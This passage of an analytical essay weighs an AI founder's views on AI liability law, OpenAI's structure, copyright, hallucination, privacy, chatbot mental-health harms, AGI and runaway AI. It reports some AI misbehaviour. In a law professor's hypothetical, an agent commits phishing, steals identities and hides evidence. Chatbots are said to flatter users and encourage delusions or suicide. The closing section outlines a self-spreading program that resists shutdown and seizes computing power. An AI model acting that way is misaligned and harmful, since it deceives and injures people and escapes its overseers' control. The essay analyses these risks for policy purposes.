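This argument is strong for models that anyone can download, since the developer can't see what happens to them afterwards. It is weaker for the companies Jablokov has in mind. A motor manufacturer has no further contact with a motor after selling it, but a company that runs a model behind an API handles every request and can refuse any of them.

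Ng was arguing against SB 1047, a California bill that would have covered models costing more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to take reasonable care to prevent disasters, such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage, including disasters other people caused with the model's help. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how risky their use was. California passed the milder SB 53 a year later. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that SB 53 had lost liability provisions and that technology industry lobbying had weakened it.

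Model makers may still be liable under existing law, but not for every harm. Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), thinks American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on them if judges see AI as socially useful. Victims would then have to prove negligence, for example in how the company tested or monitored its model. A court might also divide the blame among the model maker, the cloud provider, the company that customised the agent and the user who gave it the task.

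Gabriel Weil, a law professor, thinks negligence is too narrow a test. When a driver hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, expects courts to ask only whether AI companies followed established safety practices, not whether they should have built the system at all. He helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, for cases in which no human user is at fault. In his example, a user tells an agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent sends phishing emails, steals people's identities and hides the evidence. The victims would have to show that the same conduct by a human would be a legal wrong, and that neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it. The developer would then have to pay.

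Weil's rule would not cover Jablokov's example. A hacker who breaks into a medical records site intends the harm, so the victims could not use SB 358 against the model's developer and would have to prove negligence. The liability clause in the SAFE AI Act draft seems to have the same gap. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, and a model that helps a criminal as asked may not have done anything unintended. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would also make it easier for third parties to sue developers when AI agents cause harm, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). Some senators from both parties come closer to Jablokov's position. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that they want civil and criminal liability for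 makers as well as users when someone misuses an advanced model.

Dean Ball, who later worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, doubts that lawsuits are the right tool. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, he warns that they could halt the growth of the software industry and compares them to a casino where a lucky few win large sums. He would rather have AI companies and their customers divide foreseeable risks by contract, perhaps with AI systems negotiating for both sides. A florist would get more generous cover than a hospital, and the AI company would get protection from lawsuits in return. Ball admits that this would not suit catastrophes such as an accidental pandemic. It is also awkward for bystanders, such as patients whose records a hacker steals, because they had no part in negotiating the contract, though Ball suggests it could set money aside for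 them.

A model maker can also use contracts to avoid responsibility. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, asserts in a model bill that leading developers routinely use contracts with other businesses to disclaim liability and pass it downstream. It adds that these developers are best placed to prevent harm because only they have access to the training data, test results and controls. Senator Cynthia Lummis has proposed nearly the opposite, limiting the liability of developers who disclose how their models work (VentureBeat, *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*).

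Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* describes a bill that would prevent companies from enforcing contract terms that unreasonably limit liability. The bill would also treat a company that substantially modifies an AI product as a developer. Pryon would probably count as the developer of its own platform, and so might a partner that reworked the software before selling it under another name. Ball notes that software companies usually sell their products as is and disclaim all liability. If Pryon's contracts do the same, Jablokov's promise to answer for what customers build would do little for anyone who gets hurt.

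## Five practices for which he blames the leading AI companies

Jablokov has expanded his list of taboos that he says the leading laboratories broke. In June 2023 he told Semafor that OpenAI was terrified of Google's DeepMind and Microsoft was annoyed at Google's search engine, so the two did things the field had considered taboo, such as releasing software that hallucinates. By the end of that year he was also objecting to copyrighted training data. By early 2025 his list had five taboos, and he told Triangle Tweener Talks that breaking them proved certain AI companies "run like criminal organizations". When Wingo asked whether Anthropic was different, Jablokov replied that companies fall on a spectrum and gave Apple as an example of a careful one.

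### Turning a non-profit into a business

Donors can deduct gifts to a charity from their taxes, so a charity can attract resources that a business could not. Jablokov says that if a charity can then become a company, everybody should start as a charity, because investors would "take the immediate tax write off" and receive shares five or ten years later. He also thinks donations gave OpenAI spare computing power, which it used to copy the web.

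OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015 and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Its first restructuring plan would have ended the non-profit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). After long talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, the company adopted a different plan in October 2025. OpenAI's *Our structure* explains that the non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the business and can replace them. The business is a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated mission as well as profit. The Foundation held 26% of it, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest.

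The non-profit still has legal control, but how much that means is disputable. A critic named Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the control "is illusory" because the non-profit had never imposed its values on the business. The non-profit did try once, in November 2023, when its board dismissed Sam Altman. He returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. The Foundation's safety committee can stop a release, but at the time of the restructuring all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board.

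The Foundation held $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a New York Times report on its tax filing quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It gave away about $41 million that year, or roughly one dollar for every $4,000 it held, though it had owned the new shares for only two months.

Jablokov said that Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder and early donor, was trying to correct the conversion in court. Musk lost on 18 May 2026. The jury took two hours to decide that he had sued too late, and the judge agreed (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Neither ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. Musk announced an appeal (The Decoder, 2026). Three weeks after the verdict, OpenAI said it had filed confidential paperwork for a stock market listing. The company was by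 then worth $852 billion (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*).

The tax argument doesn't fit these events well. Musk gave tens of millions of dollars and got no shares. Donations to OpenAI totaled roughly $130 million, while Microsoft invested $1 billion in the for-profit arm in 2019 alone. That was a year before GPT-3 showed what a model trained on a large part of the web could do. Investors probably paid for much more of the copying than donors did. Google and Meta, which were never charities, also trained on the web.

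### Copying the web

Jablokov told Krietzberg, "We didn't take copyrighted content off people's website." He thinks American laboratories have no standing to complain about distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Some of them accused DeepSeek of it, and he told Business North Carolina that the Chinese company had "pulled the same stunt as OpenAI".

He probably remembers the old norm as simpler than it was. In 2006, the year he co-founded Yap, Google researchers released counts of word sequences from about a trillion words of public web pages for others to use in building language models. Search engines had been copying the web for years. None of this produced articles or pictures that competed with the originals, so the norm may have been about what people did with the copies.

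In the interview, he cited Thomson Reuters v. Ross, which a federal judge in Delaware had decided three days earlier. Ross Intelligence had used summaries from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database, to build a rival search tool. The judge, Stephanos Bibas, rejected its defence of fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Jablokov was right that competition between the two products mattered. But Ross's tool pointed lawyers to existing court opinions and wrote nothing itself, and Bibas stressed that the case did not concern generative AI. Ross appealed.

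Two rulings on generative AI followed in June 2025, both from federal judges in San Francisco, and both were better for the companies:

- William Alsup held that Anthropic's training of its models on books was fair use, and so was scanning books it had bought. Keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not. The company had downloaded more than seven million of them.
- Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors who sued had offered too little evidence that its models would harm the market for their books. He added that in many circumstances such training would be illegal, and that better-prepared authors might win.

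Anthropic then settled with the authors for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 books. The settlement covers past copying and gives the company no licence for future use. In November 2025, a Munich court took a stricter view and found that OpenAI had infringed copyright because its models had memorised song lyrics.

Some cases have ended without an answer. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a suit by programmers who alleged that OpenAI and Microsoft had taken their public code. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit* reports that the programmers had not made clear enough that they were challenging the use of their code as input. Outsiders often don't know what went into a model. California now requires developers to disclose this, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has challenged the law. A district judge refused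 to block it, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

Jablokov's best evidence is the pirated books, because it is hard to defend a company that could have bought them but downloaded them from pirate sites instead. He also treats it as settled that training itself wrongs authors, which is a much more open question.

### Releasing systems that state falsehoods

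Jablokov says that computer engineers used to get paid for predictable results, such as a light that goes on when someone presses a button. He says that language models "started saying things that weren't true", and that the companies released them anyway because they were racing each other.

He mistakenly calls this "the alignment problem". Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals that its developers or users intend, and a model can hallucinate even while pursuing those goals. OpenAI researchers argued in 2025 that hallucinations persist largely because tests give credit for a lucky guess and none for answering "I don't know". The two problems do overlap, for example when a model has the right answer but gives a false one that the user would prefer.

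He also confuses predictability with truth. A developer can set a language model to give the same answer every time, and that answer may still be wrong. His own early work on speech recognition, at IBM and Yap, also relied on probabilities and often got words wrong. The better distinction is that a customer could play back a voicemail and spot the mistake, while someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject may have nothing to check the answer against.

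His explanation for the release is quite convincing. Google had kept its own chatbot from the public, partly out of caution, until ChatGPT became very popular. It then announced Bard in February 2023 with an advertisement that contained a factual error about a space telescope, and its parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Hallucinations have continued to cause trouble. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a database of court cases in which someone relied on material that AI had invented, and by 2026 it had more than a thousand entries.

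### Exposing private queries to human reviewers

Jablokov says that workers in Kenya or elsewhere may be reading what people type into a chatbot, though people assume it is as private as a search engine. He blames reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare several answers to the same prompt and choose the best. The developer trains a second model to predict these choices, then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score well with that model.

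RLHF does not necessarily involve anyone's private chats, because a developer can pay people to write the prompts, though it can also use prompts from real users. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI took many prompts from customers who had tried its models, and about 40 contractors wrote and rated answers. Reviewing user chats is a separate practice. A company may have staff read conversations to investigate abuse or check quality without using them for RLHF, and it may train on conversations that no person reads. The Kenyan workers he mentions are probably those described in a January 2023 Time magazine report, but their job was to label violent and sexual text so that OpenAI could build a filter.

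Chatbots and search engines both normally encrypt the connection, and the company running the service can read what users send, so encryption does not distinguish the two products either.

The technology of his own generation had the same problem. In 2009 the BBC reported that SpinVox, a British rival of Yap, was sending voicemails to call centres abroad for people to type up. Ten years later Bloomberg reported that Amazon had thousands of people listening to Alexa recordings. Both stories caused a scandal, so the norm did exist, but companies were breaking it well before ChatGPT.

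His practical warning is still good, and chats can get out in more ways than he listed. In May 2025 a court hearing the New York Times's copyright suit ordered OpenAI to keep conversations that users had deleted. In November it ordered the company to hand over 20 million anonymised conversations. Anthropic changed its terms in August 2025 so that it could train on consumers' chats unless they opted out. The large vendors generally promise not to train on business customers' data by default, but that does not help when an employee pastes a client's file into a personal account. His lawyer friends complain about this, and the employer may have to report a breach even if nobody at the AI company looks at the file.

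### Promoting AI as near-divine and as a therapist

The worst of the five, in Jablokov's view, is that companies announce that AGI is coming and their scientists then recommend chatbots for mental health support. The announcements lead some people to think of the chatbot as all-knowing, "like a burning bush", so a person in distress may believe it when it says something harmful. He says adults and teenagers have killed themselves as a result.

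He did not name the scientists. One may have been Lilian Weng, then a head of safety at OpenAI, who wrote in September 2023 that a talk with ChatGPT about stress had left her feeling heard. She added that she had never tried therapy, "but this is probably it?" The best-known death at the time of his interview was that of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who had become attached to a Character.AI chatbot. His mother sued the company in October 2024, and it agreed to settle in January 2026.

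Many more cases followed. The parents of Adam Raine, who was 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025. That October the company estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The estimate shows how many people turn to ChatGPT in that state, but not whether ChatGPT caused their distress. Tech Policy Press reported in "Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI" (October 2026) that eight state attorneys general sued the company on 14 October, after Florida had done so in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI points to its protections for young users and says it wants to work with the states.

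Jablokov deserves credit for raising this in February 2025, before most of the lawsuits and before the press had written much about users who came to see chatbots as spiritual guides. He is less convincing when he blames talk of AGI, because a company could stop that talk and still sell a chatbot that lonely teenagers find hard to leave. The private suits mostly blame the product's design, saying it flattered people, kept them talking and became a substitute for friends. Jablokov gave a better explanation when he told Wingo that consumer companies try to maximise the time people spend on a platform, while Pryon tries to get a doctor or nurse an answer and send them back to work.

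AI support can sometimes help. In March 2025, researchers at Dartmouth College reported a trial with 210 adults of a chatbot designed for therapy. Staff watched for emergencies. Symptoms of depression fell by about half on average among participants given the chatbot, much more than among those still waiting for access. General-purpose chatbots do not provide this supervision.

He also accuses the companies of hiding behind "2:30". This is almost certainly a mistranscription of Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from liability for what other people post. The law probably does not protect a chatbot's maker, because the model composes the words itself. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law, have said it does not cover generative AI.

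### AGI and brute force

Jablokov has mocked talk of AGI since at least 2023, when he complained that AI was "full of carnival barkers and drama llamas". He prefers "augmented intelligence" that helps people do their jobs. In 2025 he told Wingo that AGI would not exist on this type of hardware. When asked to say more, he brought up consciousness and the idea that human brains may be quantum computers. The quantum idea is a minority view among scientists, and consciousness is beside the point because a machine could do most intellectual work without it.

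He told Krietzberg that the largest companies were trying to reach AGI by "brute force", buying ever more chips, and compared them to an elephant that wants to become a whale. He prefers the example of a desert animal, which has to make every drop of water count. Pryon is like the desert animal because it had less money for computing than its West Coast rivals and, he says, had to write more efficient software.

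Many experts shared his doubts. In a survey published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. Sam Altman, by contrast, saw AGI "coming into view", Barfield (2025) reported that month in *Startups and academics clash*. In October, even Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, gave what Roytburg (2025) called a sobering assessment of the field's progress.

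The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes the argument more precisely. He says that language models learn statistical patterns and fail on cases unlike their training data, and that progress requires combining them with software that handles explicit symbols and rules. He has also made predictions that are easier to test than anything Jablokov has offered. In 2022 he listed five things he thought AI would not be able to do by 2029, including turning ordinary written proofs into a form that a computer can check.

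Events in 2026 have counted against both men's views. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem" (Understanding AI, November 2026) reported that the company's model Claude had found the proof with him. The proof is 17 million lines of code that a computer can check. Marcus could answer that the checking software is the kind of symbolic tool he recommends. Jablokov has no similar reply, because the result came from one of the large laboratories he expected to fail, on the general type of hardware he dismissed.

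This doesn't mean that AGI has arrived. "How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?" (Epoch AI, November 2026) tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch's own research. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, and the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt.

Jablokov was partly right about brute force. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier" (Anthropic, December 2026) that better algorithms have contributed most of the recent growth in what models can do. The company trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, which would have put them below the reporting threshold in Biden's 2023 order. But Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because finding a better algorithm takes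 many experiments. Companies with a lot of computing power are therefore also better able to search for more efficient methods.

Another of his reasons for expecting trouble has not held up so far. He told Semafor that AI-made text would fill the web and that training on it would give future models "tumors and cancers". Researchers showed in 2024 that models get worse if each generation is trained only on the previous one's output. In other experiments, keeping the human text and adding AI-made text to it largely avoided the damage, and developers now deliberately train on a lot of synthetic data.

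### Whether AI is a bubble

When Krietzberg asked whether AI was a bubble, Jablokov said that it could be, but that people had also expected an American recession that never came. He said a crash would "shake out the carpetbaggers" and leave the serious companies, as the dot-com crash left Amazon and Google. He also named Facebook as a survivor, although it did not exist until 2004. This view is convenient for Jablokov, who sells AI, because it presents a crash as good for the AI companies that deserve to survive.

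His more useful remark on the subject came in 2023, when he said AI companies were charging less than their services cost in order to get customers hooked, so either prices would rise or somebody would have to find more efficient methods. The second happened. Epoch AI (September 2026), in "AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology", estimated that the cost of reaching a given test score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The companies have spent the savings and more on growth. O'Brien wrote in June 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, had all been losing money. A bubble is therefore still possible, but the product plainly works, so overspending would have to be what burst it.

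### A small system that nobody could stop

Jablokov is sceptical about AGI and told Wingo that it could not exist on the hardware in data centres. Yet he later told Krietzberg that "some lonely person in a little garage" might release a very small program that trains itself, "like a single cell organism". He said "you're not going to be able to stop it", because it would spread through all the world's data centres regardless of borders or encryption.

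Krietzberg then asked about the risk of human extinction. Jablokov replied with the story of his career and of JD Vance's investment in Pryon, and never gave an estimate. Elsewhere in the interview he guessed that such a system would care about exploring and asking questions, not about selling advertisements, and that it would need electricity. People who worry about extinction also start from that need. They argue that whatever an AI system wants, it will have reason to secure power and computers and to keep anyone from switching it off, and that humans may be in the way. Jablokov describes most of this danger, then says "the fun part" is that everybody has a seat at the table.

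Falling computing requirements make the garage scenario somewhat more plausible. "A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks" (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. If that continued for five years, a result that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 10^22, which a single high-end chip from 2023 could perform in roughly a year. But the large companies would be far ahead by then. AI also still has difficulty teaching itself. In "Can AI automate AI R&D yet?", Epoch AI (October 2026) asked two leading models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. With thousands of dollars to spend on experiments, they achieved 15% and 2% of the human method's gain.

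If he is right, most of the rules governments have discussed would not address the danger. Neither a reporting requirement that starts at 10^26 operations nor a licence for the largest developers would cover a hobbyist. To catch the program before its release, governments would have to monitor ordinary researchers and their computers. That would burden newcomers far more than anything he accuses the big firms of seeking.

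Data centres are a better place to intervene, because his imagined system becomes dangerous by spreading into them and fairly few companies run most of the capacity. Governments could make those companies check who rents large amounts of computing power, watch for programs that copy themselves, and practise cutting off infected machines. There is a partial precedent from 1988, when a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a small program that copied itself across the early internet and disabled thousands of computers. A court later convicted him, but administrators ended the outbreak by disconnecting their machines and fixing the flaws the program used. The US government then funded a centre to coordinate responses to such emergencies.

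Morris's program could not learn, but a program that can learn might get around each fix. Jablokov told Wingo that every technology goes through three acts: an innocent beginning, then misuse, then regulation. Regulation would have to come first for a system that nobody can stop.
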